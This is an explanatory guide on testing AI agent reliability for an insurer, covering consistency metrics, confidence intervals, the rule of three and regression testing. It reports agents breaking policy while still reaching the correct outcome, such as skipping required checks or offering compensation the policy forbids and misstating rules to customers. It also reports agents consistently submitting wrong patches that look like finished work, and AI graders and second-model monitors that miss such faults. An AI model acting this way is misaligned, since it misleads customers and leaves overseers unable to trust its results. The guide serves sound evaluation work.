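An agent's average success rate over many tasks is not enough to calculate pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts at a task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, in fields that included car insurance. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs. With a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It actually did so on 47.5%, because its successes were concentrated in tasks that it solved every time.

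Kimi K3's average success rate was 57.4%, only 9 points below Opus 5's, but it passed all 20 runs on just 17.6% of the tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. Passing all 20 runs is a strict standard, since an agent with a 97% chance of success on each run would do it only 54% of the time. It still separates Opus 5 from Kimi K3 much more clearly than the average does.

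Consistency can also depend on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, labels its tasks "go", "divert" or "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. The insurer should therefore calculate pass^k separately for each stratum.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability. They drew the dimensions from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car safety, and devised twelve metrics to measure them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

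| Dimension | Metric | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between runs on success or failure |
| | Types of action | Similarity in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, relative to normal |
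| | Environment | Success rate with renamed fields or new date formats, relative to normal |
| | Wording | Success rate with paraphrased instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | Closeness of each stated confidence to the result |
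| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | Mildness of the violations that occur |

For outcome consistency, the score of a single task is

$$s_t = (2\hat{p}_t-1)^2$$

where p̂_t is the observed success rate on task t. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. Over five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Five runs make agents look a little too consistent. If every result were a coin toss, the score would still average 0.2.

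According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results, an earlier version of the formula scored a task zero unless all its runs had the same result. Older scores therefore can't be compared with current ones.

Fault robustness compares the success rate with injected faults, Acc_fault, to the normal success rate, Acc₀:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

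An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when tools fail would score 0.90. The two other robustness metrics have the same form.

For predictability, the agent states its confidence, c_i, after each task. The result, y_i, is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent's loss on the task is

$$L_i = (c_i-y_i)^2$$

If an agent is 90% confident of success on a task, its loss is 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The usual Brier score is the average loss over all tasks. Rabanser and colleagues subtract that average from 1, so that higher is better.

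The safety score depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how bad the violations are:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

A task's worst violation counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. An agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, has a safety score of 0.98.

Rabanser and colleagues average the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into one figure for overall reliability. They leave out safety because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%, and good scores on the other measures would hide this. They treat safety as a separate constraint that an agent must meet.

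### What the experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 tasks in one part of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The Amazon team had not found any of these 26 faulty, but Kirgis and colleagues had flagged five of them.

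Each agent ran each task five times. The researchers also tried five paraphrases of each instruction, injected faults into tool calls, and changed the format of the data. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which imitated hurried typing, and judged the safety of the traces.

**Consistency.** Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 in the tracker. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the output where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so the conditions weren't quite equal.

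**Robustness.** Most agents scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats. Their scores for paraphrased instructions varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96.

The fault test was milder than it sounds. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the injector automatically retries the call up to three times, so an agent would see only about 2% of its calls fail. The insurer should run harsher fault tests of its own before concluding that an agent can cope with a failing claims system.

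**Predictability.** Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their success rates than older models' was, but it was a poor guide to which tasks they had failed. Depending on the agent, a success had higher confidence than a failure 54% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence scores that helped at all in choosing which results to accept. An insurer that wants its agent to escalate cases when unsure first needs to test how well the agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

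A good Brier score does not show that an agent's confidence distinguishes the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. The third-ranked agent in the tracker succeeded on 80% of tasks and scored 0.81, where higher is better, but it would have scored at least 0.84 by stating 80% confidence on every task. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, although the Brier score partly depends on it.

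**Safety.** The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA.

This conclusion partly reflects how the scales work. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. But an agent can score well on reliability while failing most tasks. The agent with 17% accuracy scored 0.92 for robustness and 0.80 for outcome consistency, the latter mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. Starting that high, overall reliability had little room to rise. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge in *New Paper* that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because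 it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years, though they expect each further tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and the researchers say other harnesses could give quite different results. They leave checking the safety judge against human judgments to future work. All the leading models in the study now have successors. The individual metrics are therefore more useful to the insurer than the model ranking or the overall score.

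### Objections to measuring reliability separately

One objection is that enough capability would make these metrics redundant, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. This objection has a mathematical basis for outcome consistency, because an agent with an average success rate of a cannot score below (2a − 1)². At a success rate of 80%, the consistency score can be anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so it adds a lot of information, but at 99% it must be at least 0.96.

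Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They think an agent working alone in a high-stakes job would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before its reliability stopped mattering. The reply is convincing for the agents they tested, none of which averaged more than 80%. Even at 99.9%, the insurer would have 10 failures in 10,000 requests, and no one could tell from the success rate whether those were needless escalations or refused cancer treatments.

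Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A writing assistant shouldn't produce the same story every time, and an agent that can reach its goal by several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let users leave out any metric that doesn't suit the task.

The insurer needs the agent to make the same decision each time it receives the same request. The insurer also needs to know whether the agent read both the plan and the doctor's notes before refusing, but has little reason to care which one it opened first. A metric that compares the order of all actions would penalise this harmless difference.

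### Agents that fail the same way every time

High consistency can be bad if an agent is consistently wrong. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models each try to fix 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, five times per bug. Mehta compared how often the models submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the project's tests.

| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs with a correct patch | Bugs with five wrong patches |
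|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Mehta calls it a *silent semantic failure* when an agent submits a patch for a bug in all five runs and every patch is wrong. Such bugs accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs. Nothing crashed and no patch was empty, so monitoring only whether the agent finished would have shown a perfect record on these bugs. Gemini submitted patches less often, which made more of its failures visible.

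The wrong patches often came from the same misunderstanding. One bug silently converted data to another type when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but in all five runs, Claude kept it and added a warning about it.

Mehta also found that an agent's wrong patches for the same bug were far more alike than patches for different bugs. This is weak evidence that the agent repeated the same misunderstanding, because any two attempts at a bug will probably change the same part of the program, and the individual cases are stronger evidence.

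Asking Claude and GPT-5 to state their understanding of the bug before editing hardly changed their success rates. Claude's went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

In another test, Mehta fixed ten of the bugs before giving the agents the original bug reports. The right response was to change nothing, but every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of its runs. The insurer could include similar tasks, such as a request for a scan that a nurse approved yesterday.

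These models are no longer current, and the tests in SWE-bench Verified may reject some valid patches. On eight of the 50 bugs, every model failed in every run, so some of those tasks may be faulty. But the measurement problem does not depend on the exact rates, because outcome consistency would give GPT-5 a perfect score on each of the 19 bugs it always got wrong.

An insurer can't check an AI agent's coverage decision by having the agent make it again, because the agent may repeat its mistake. An agent that misreads the criteria for a new cancer drug might refuse every patient who needs it, and the repeated refusals would look like careful application of a rule. The insurer should run each test task several times and group the tasks by whether the agent always, sometimes or never passes them. Its clinicians can then look for a shared cause among the tasks the agent never passes.

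### Breaking the rules on the way to the right result

An agent can also reach the correct result in a way the insurer forbids. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o agents that manage simulated cloud resources, running each of three scenarios three times. Besides task completion, they searched the execution logs to measure *policy adherence*, which they defined as looking up the relevant policy before acting.

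| Scenario | Task completed | Checks before actions | Policy adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut costs by shutting down little-used servers | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Close public access to sensitive data | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Find the cause of a slow payment service | 33% | 53% | 0% |

In the cost scenario, the agent always used its tools in the right order but looked up the policy in only one run out of three. A test that checked only tool order would have missed the skipped lookups. The agent didn't necessarily break the policy in the other two runs, though. It never shut down a server, because it stopped to ask for permission. The policies called for approval of such changes, so asking may have been right, even though it counted as a failure to complete the task.

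The data scenario is a clearer example of a hidden fault. The agent closed public access every time, but it did the required checks first in only one run out of three.

The study is too small to establish how common such faults are, but it does show that a language model used as a grader can miss rule violations. One gave the payment scenario 100% for safety, although the logs showed that the agent never looked up the policy before acting and broke the rules protecting live systems an average of twice per run. Where a rule concerns whether certain steps happen, or in what order, the insurer should have a program check the trace.

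Larger collections of traces contain similar faults. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, examined 32 airline conversations in which GPT-5 got full marks but a model judge had flagged a violation of procedure. The violation was real in 30 of them. For example, GPT-5 offered compensation that the policy did not allow, or misstated the cancellation rules. A customer might act on such false information even though the final database is correct.

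But many violations are trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks traces against an agent's written rules, and applies it to customer-service runs with perfect scores. In 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's traces, the agent sent the customer a message and called a tool in the same step. In another 11, it did a calculation without the required calculator, which could more easily lead to a wrong charge. A count of violations would therefore mostly measure breaches of message format.

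### Sorting failures by severity

To keep trivial violations from obscuring dangerous ones, the insurer should assign each failure to a *severity class*. Aviation regulators do this with four classes, from minor to catastrophic, and require the worst failures to be the rarest. The insurer's classes might look like this:

| Class | Example | Can the insurer undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The agent escalates a request that it could have decided | Yes, at the cost of a nurse's time |
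| Moderate | It approves a treatment that the plan does not cover | Sometimes, by recovering the payment |
| Serious | It refuses a routine treatment that the plan covers | Partly, if the doctor appeals |
| Critical | It refuses an urgent treatment, or sends a patient's file to a stranger | Often not |

The insurer's doctors and nurses should define the classes before the test and write examples for each, so that nobody can downgrade a failure after seeing the results. The boundaries between classes affect how much a failure counts. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, the safety judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions place the exposure of personal data between 6 and 8. The researchers convert that range to "medium", so a leak counts half as much as a "high" violation.

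Even with sensible boundaries, multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity can give very different agents the same score. If one agent commits 40 low-severity violations in 1,000 tasks and another commits 10 high-severity ones, weights of 0.25 and 1 give both a score of 0.99. Pan and colleagues, in their paper on reliability engineering, observe that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, which makes an average especially uninformative. The insurer should report the number of failures in each class alongside any weighted total.

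Pan and colleagues would also measure *recoverability*, meaning whether people can detect a failure, stop it and reverse its effects. The insurer could enter a few wrong refusals into the test system and record how long staff take to find and correct them. A wrong refusal found within an hour might not delay the patient's treatment, but the same mistake could belong in a higher class if staff find it only through an appeal.

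## How many tasks and repeated runs are enough?

Every success rate from a test is an estimate, because a suite contains only a sample of the tasks an agent could be given. Suppose the insurer's agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks drawn at random from the request log. With another 100, it might have succeeded on 86 or 93. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 83% to 94%. If the insurer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

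These limits come from the Wilson score interval:

$$\frac{s+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{s(n-s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

Here s is the number of successes, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

A simpler and more common method, the normal approximation, starts from the observed success rate, p̂ = s/n:

$$\hat{p}\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals of this kind, which rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. This works for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but in a small suite the intervals can be badly misleading when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an agent passes all 20 of its tasks, the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, with no allowance for chance, while the Wilson interval runs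 from 84% to 100%. The normal method estimates the size of the chance error from the observed rate, so a lucky result also looks like a precise one. The Wilson interval instead includes all the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked normal intervals on simulated tests whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also favours Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results on fewer than 100 items. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed results, were too narrow in nearly every setting.

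The insurer's estimate is least certain for urgent requests, where mistakes matter most. If Agent B's 85% success rate on urgent requests came from 100 tasks, its interval would run from 77% to 91%. If 500 of 10,000 requests are urgent, the agent could therefore fail on about 47 to 117 of those 500. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tasks. For a success rate near 90%, a margin of 3 percentage points either way takes about 380 tasks, and a margin of 1 point takes about 3,500.

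### Variation between tasks and between runs

The insurer can also collect more results by running the same tasks again, but this removes only part of the uncertainty. Some of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, because the agent finds some requests harder than others. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. With T tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

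$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu})=\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/K}{T}$$

where σ_b² is the variance of the agent's true success rate from task to task, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of one task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

Suppose σ_b² is 0.04 and σ_w² is 0.05, which is possible for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time:

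| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

Running 100 tasks ten times each takes five times as many runs as running 200 tasks once each, but the estimate is no more precise. Even unlimited runs of the same 100 tasks would not reduce the standard error below 2.0 points.

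The relative size of the two variances differs greatly between tests. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, an agent got full marks in all five runs on 42 of 50 tasks and never got full marks on 6 others, so repeats added very little. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, 16 of 32 scenarios had mixed results over five runs.

Testers also have to decide whether they want to measure the agent's performance on these particular tasks or on the work in general. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a small coding agent that solved about 20% of 128 tasks, with four runs of each. Rerunning the same tasks would typically move the score by about 1.0 point. But 66% of the variance came from differences between tasks, so with 128 new tasks of the same kind, the standard error would be about 3.0 points. The insurer needs the larger figure because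 next month's requests will be new.

Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, to zero doesn't solve the problem of random variation in its scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores of a single combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and scores varied at temperature zero too. Miller notes that lowering the temperature can also turn variation between runs into variation between tasks. For example, a model might now always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to get right 40% of the time. The total uncertainty would be the same, but repeated runs could no longer reduce it.

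The best number of runs also depends on what tasks cost. If writing a task costs c_task and running it once costs c_run, the most precise result for a fixed budget comes from about

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\times\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

runs of each task. Suppose a task costs the insurer $100 in clinicians' time and each run costs $5, including grading. With the variances above, the formula gives five runs. A budget of $30,000 would then pay for 240 tasks run five times each, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Spending the same money on single runs would pay for 285 tasks and give a standard error of 1.8 points. If the insurer will reuse the tasks for later versions, the cost of writing them is spread over several tests, and fewer runs of more tasks become better value.

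Nobody knows the two variances in advance, so the insurer should first estimate them by running perhaps 50 tasks five times each. It needs some repeated runs anyway to measure pass^k.

### Related tasks

The formula for the standard error assumes that the tasks are independent draws, but tasks often share a source. If the insurer writes five versions of each of 20 real requests, it has 100 tasks, but an agent that misunderstands one of the originals will probably fail all five versions of it. The number of independent tasks that would give the same precision is

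$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. If ρ is 0.5, the insurer's 100 tasks are worth only 33. A success rate of 90% would then have an interval of about 75% to 96%, instead of 83% to 94%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect by giving a small AI model school maths problems generated from templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of problems to another when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignored the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

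The effect was much weaker for programming tasks from the same software project. Forty tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random. The correlation was 0.74 for the maths templates but about 0.04 for the software projects, so the insurer can't rely on a correlation from someone else's benchmark. It could estimate its own from earlier tests, using requests that share a patient, a clinic, a drug or a coverage rule. Qiu found that results from ten other agents were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new agent, though not for every agent.

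Testers make a similar mistake when they count repeated runs as separate tasks. For example, *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) includes an interval calculated as if 50 tasks run five times each were 250 observations. With the variances in the insurer's example, this method would give a standard error of 1.9 points, when the correct figure for new tasks is 3.2. Testers can avoid this by averaging each task's runs and calculating the standard error from the 50 averages.

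### When the agent makes no mistakes

Suppose the agent has a probability p of making some serious mistake on each request. The chance that it makes none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

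Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the insurer can claim a failure rate below 1%, but it would need about 30,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the 1% claim would then require about 470 runs. The rule also applies within a stratum. If the agent makes no mistakes on 100 urgent requests, its failure rate there could still be 3%, which would mean 15 failures in 10,000 requests of all kinds.

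The 300 runs have to be on 300 different tasks. If an agent always fails on the same 5% of requests and succeeds on the rest, it has a 21% chance of passing 30 random tasks. Running each of those tasks ten times would then produce 300 runs without a failure. The agent's chance of passing 300 different random tasks is less than one in a million.

A clean record is weaker evidence if the grader misses errors. If the grader passes 30% of wrong decisions, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/n to 4.3/n, so 300 clean runs support only a claim that the error rate is below 1.4%, rather than 1%. Readers of published tests often can't make this correction. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on testing agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

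### Looking at the results more than once

The rule of three also assumes that the insurer tests once and accepts the result. Suppose the agent's failure rate is 1%, and the insurer will deploy it if it completes 300 runs without a failure. The agent has about a 5% chance of passing. If it doesn't pass, the team might adjust the prompt and try again with 300 new tasks. If the adjustments make no difference, the chance of at least one clean batch in ten attempts is about 40%. A report on only the clean batch would not show that the agent had failed earlier ones.

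The insurer should therefore set the number of tasks, the number of runs and the stopping rule before it sees any results, and report every batch. If it wants to allow ten attempts, it can keep the overall risk at 5% by limiting each attempt to a 0.5% risk. Each batch then needs about 530 clean runs instead of 300.

The same thing happens when a team looks at many results at once. If the insurer calculates 95% intervals for 20 independent groups of requests, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate. Arawjo describes a developer testing eight models with five prompts each, which allows 780 pairwise comparisons. Arawjo's software widens the intervals so that all of them are likely to contain their true values. Without such a correction, a group that stands out is a reason to run a new test on that group.

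### Why testing alone can't establish very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. A critical system in an airliner might be required to have a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

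Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. By the same reasoning, after 30,000 runs without a failure, the insurer should give even odds of a failure in its next 30,000 requests.

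Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The insurer can run many copies of its agent at once, so it would not have to wait centuries, but it would have to pay for every run. At $5 each, 30,000 runs would cost $150,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take three million runs.

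Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said that the lowest failure probability testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can feasibly collect. They were correcting engineers who had taken these arguments to mean that no one can demonstrate a probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any software. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main source of doubt then becomes the accuracy of the test environment and the grader. For example, an insurer whose agent completed 30,000 runs without a failure in a copy of its claims system would still have to check whether the failure could have occurred in that copy.

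### What can supplement testing

A good record with earlier products adds less confidence in a new one than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all n projects so far, an observer with no other information should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes. Mathematical proof can give stronger assurance about a program, but it applies to a formal description, which may not match the real system.

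Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which runs the agent mostly under the conditions most likely to cause failures, such as corrupted memory or failing tools. For the insurer, this could reveal a dangerous fault in far fewer runs than random sampling would, but it wouldn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

The most practical approach is to design the system so that the agent doesn't have to be as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which engineers could never assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Plants that needed greater reliability used separate safety mechanisms. The insurer could use a short, conventional program to block any letter whose patient number doesn't match the request, and could remove the agent's permission to refuse urgent requests. Unlike the agent, both safeguards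 are simple enough to check thoroughly.

A second AI model would be a weaker safeguard. Suppose the agent makes a certain mistake once in 100 requests and the second model misses one such mistake in 100. The combined rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the second model is no more likely to miss the mistakes the agent actually makes than other mistakes of the same kind. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Two AI models may likewise misread the same illegible fax, and in the worst case the second would catch none of the agent's mistakes. The insurer has to test the pair together, and the rule of three applies to the pair as well.

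All of this evidence applies to only one configuration of the agent. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that only another long period without failures can restore full confidence. If the insurer rewords the agent's instructions after 30,000 clean runs, those runs don't show that the new version's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

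## What is a regression set, and how is a real regression told from chance?

Any change to an agent can break something that used to work. If the insurer rewords the agent's instructions to reduce needless escalations, the agent might also stop escalating requests that need a nurse. After every change, the insurer reruns a fixed set of tasks, called a regression set, to catch such failures. Testers call a task that the old version passed and the new version fails a *negative flip*.

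The average success rate can hide negative flips. If a new version breaks 12 of 200 tasks and repairs 12 others, its score stays the same. But the repaired tasks might be routine scans that the agent used to escalate, while the broken ones might be cancer treatments that it now refuses. Even if the two groups are equally serious, the insurer is worse off, because it has learned which requests the old version gets wrong and can send those to a nurse, but it doesn't yet know where the new version fails.

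### What belongs in the set

Much of the set should come from the agent's core work, such as approving a covered scan, refusing a treatment after the patient's cover has lapsed, and escalating a borderline case. Past incidents belong there too. In its training material for companies, Anthropic recommends turning every incident in live use into a permanent test, written by the team responsible for it.

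The set should also cover actions the agent must never take. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, an insurer has an agent that writes software, and its instructions forbid it from logging the full text of responses about claims. Someone shortens the instructions and deletes that line, which looks safe because a separate check keeps tagged personal data out of the logs. The agent then logs a whole response, including a free-text field with a customer's name and phone number that nobody had tagged. The separate check still passes, and only the test for this prohibited action fails.

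Anthropic suggests that tasks an agent used to struggle with can also become regression tests once the agent is good at them. But the insurer should not add a task after only a few good runs, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% on that task has a 33% chance of passing five runs out of five. Its chance of passing 20 out of 20 is only 1%.

Even a well-chosen set will produce occasional failures. An agent that passes each of 50 tasks 99% of the time will pass all 50 in one round only about 61% of the time. If a single failure blocked a change, the insurer would block about 39% of harmless changes. Blocking a change after a single failure still makes sense for prohibited actions, because one failure proves that the agent can take such an action, whether or not the old version could too.

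### When to rerun it

The insurer should rerun the set whenever it changes any part of the deployed configuration, from the model version to the agent's permissions. Zhou points out that a new model version or an update to the documents an assistant consults can alter its behaviour without any visible change to the company's own code. For example, the insurer's agent might behave differently after someone edits the coverage criteria.

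A model provider can also change an agent's behaviour by accident, even when the customer has changed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

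Anthropic's own evaluations failed to detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Customers can do something similar on a smaller scale by rerunning their regression sets on a schedule. For example, the suite in Anthropic's training example runs every night.

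A nightly run of 50 tasks could easily miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, but would be more likely to catch it once it affected 16%. If the insurer ran a test every night and it wrongly reported a regression 5% of the time, it would also raise about 18 false alarms a year. The insurer could repeat a failed night's tasks before asking anyone to investigate.

### Separating real changes from noise

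Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and the insurer runs the whole set twice without changing anything. The two results for a task will differ if the agent passes the first time and fails the second, or the other way round. The probability of this is

$$2\times 0.9\times 0.1 = 0.18$$

On 200 tasks, about 36 results would differ. Around 18 tasks would appear to break and 18 would appear to be repaired. The 12 broken and 12 repaired tasks in the earlier example could therefore be entirely due to chance.

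Real agents' results usually differ less between runs than this, because the agents always pass some tasks and always fail others. The expected share of tasks whose results differ between two runs is twice the average variance between runs of one task. With the variance of 0.05 from the insurer's earlier example, that share would be 10%. The insurer can measure it by running the old version twice.

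To compare two versions, the insurer should give both the same tasks and look only at those where the results differ. If the change made no difference, each of these tasks is as likely to have broken as to have been repaired, like a coin toss. Suppose that 15 of 200 tasks broke and 5 were repaired. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{20}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20}\approx 0.04$$

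This is the exact McNemar test. Chance alone would produce such a split about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of a regression. The success rate fell by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 points.

Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Suppose the old version passed 180 tasks and the new one passed 170. If the insurer treated these totals as coming from two unrelated sets of tasks, it would get a p-value of about 0.13 and might dismiss the fall as noise.

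But the paired test detects only a net change. If 12 tasks break and 12 are repaired, its p-value is 1, even if all 24 changes are real. To find out whether they are real, the insurer has to rerun the individual tasks.

A single failure is weak evidence that the new version is worse at a task. If both versions have a 90% chance of success, there is still a 9% chance of a negative flip. The insurer could run each suspect task ten more times with each version, leaving out the original runs because it used them to choose the task. If the old version passes all ten and the new one passes six, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09. If the new version passes only three, the p-value is about 0.003.

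Because the insurer is testing 12 suspect tasks at once, it needs a stricter threshold than 0.05. Under the Holm correction, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to count as significant. A fall from ten passes to three would meet this threshold, but a fall to four would not. Reading the traces may show sooner whether a regression is real, for example if every failure involves the same misreading of a reworded instruction.

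### Stopping early and accepting inconclusive results

Repeated runs are expensive, so testers want to stop as soon as they have enough evidence. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, describes software that does this and can return three verdicts instead of two:

- **Fail:** the new version's success rate is significantly lower, and the observed difference is at least as large as a minimum that the team chose in advance.
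- **Pass:** there is no significant fall, and the test had enough runs to be likely to detect a fall of that size.
- **Inconclusive:** neither condition holds.

The software lets a change through if every test passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour. It blocks the change if any test fails, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. This prevents a common mistake, in which a team runs ten tasks, finds no significant difference and concludes that nothing broke.

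The insurer should set the minimum difference somewhat below the smallest fall it wants to catch. If the minimum is 10 points and the true fall is also 10 points, the observed fall will be under 10 points about half the time, and the software won't report a failure. Bhardwaj's promised detection rate of 90% therefore doesn't hold for a fall of that size.

For early stopping, Bhardwaj uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. After each run, the software updates a score:

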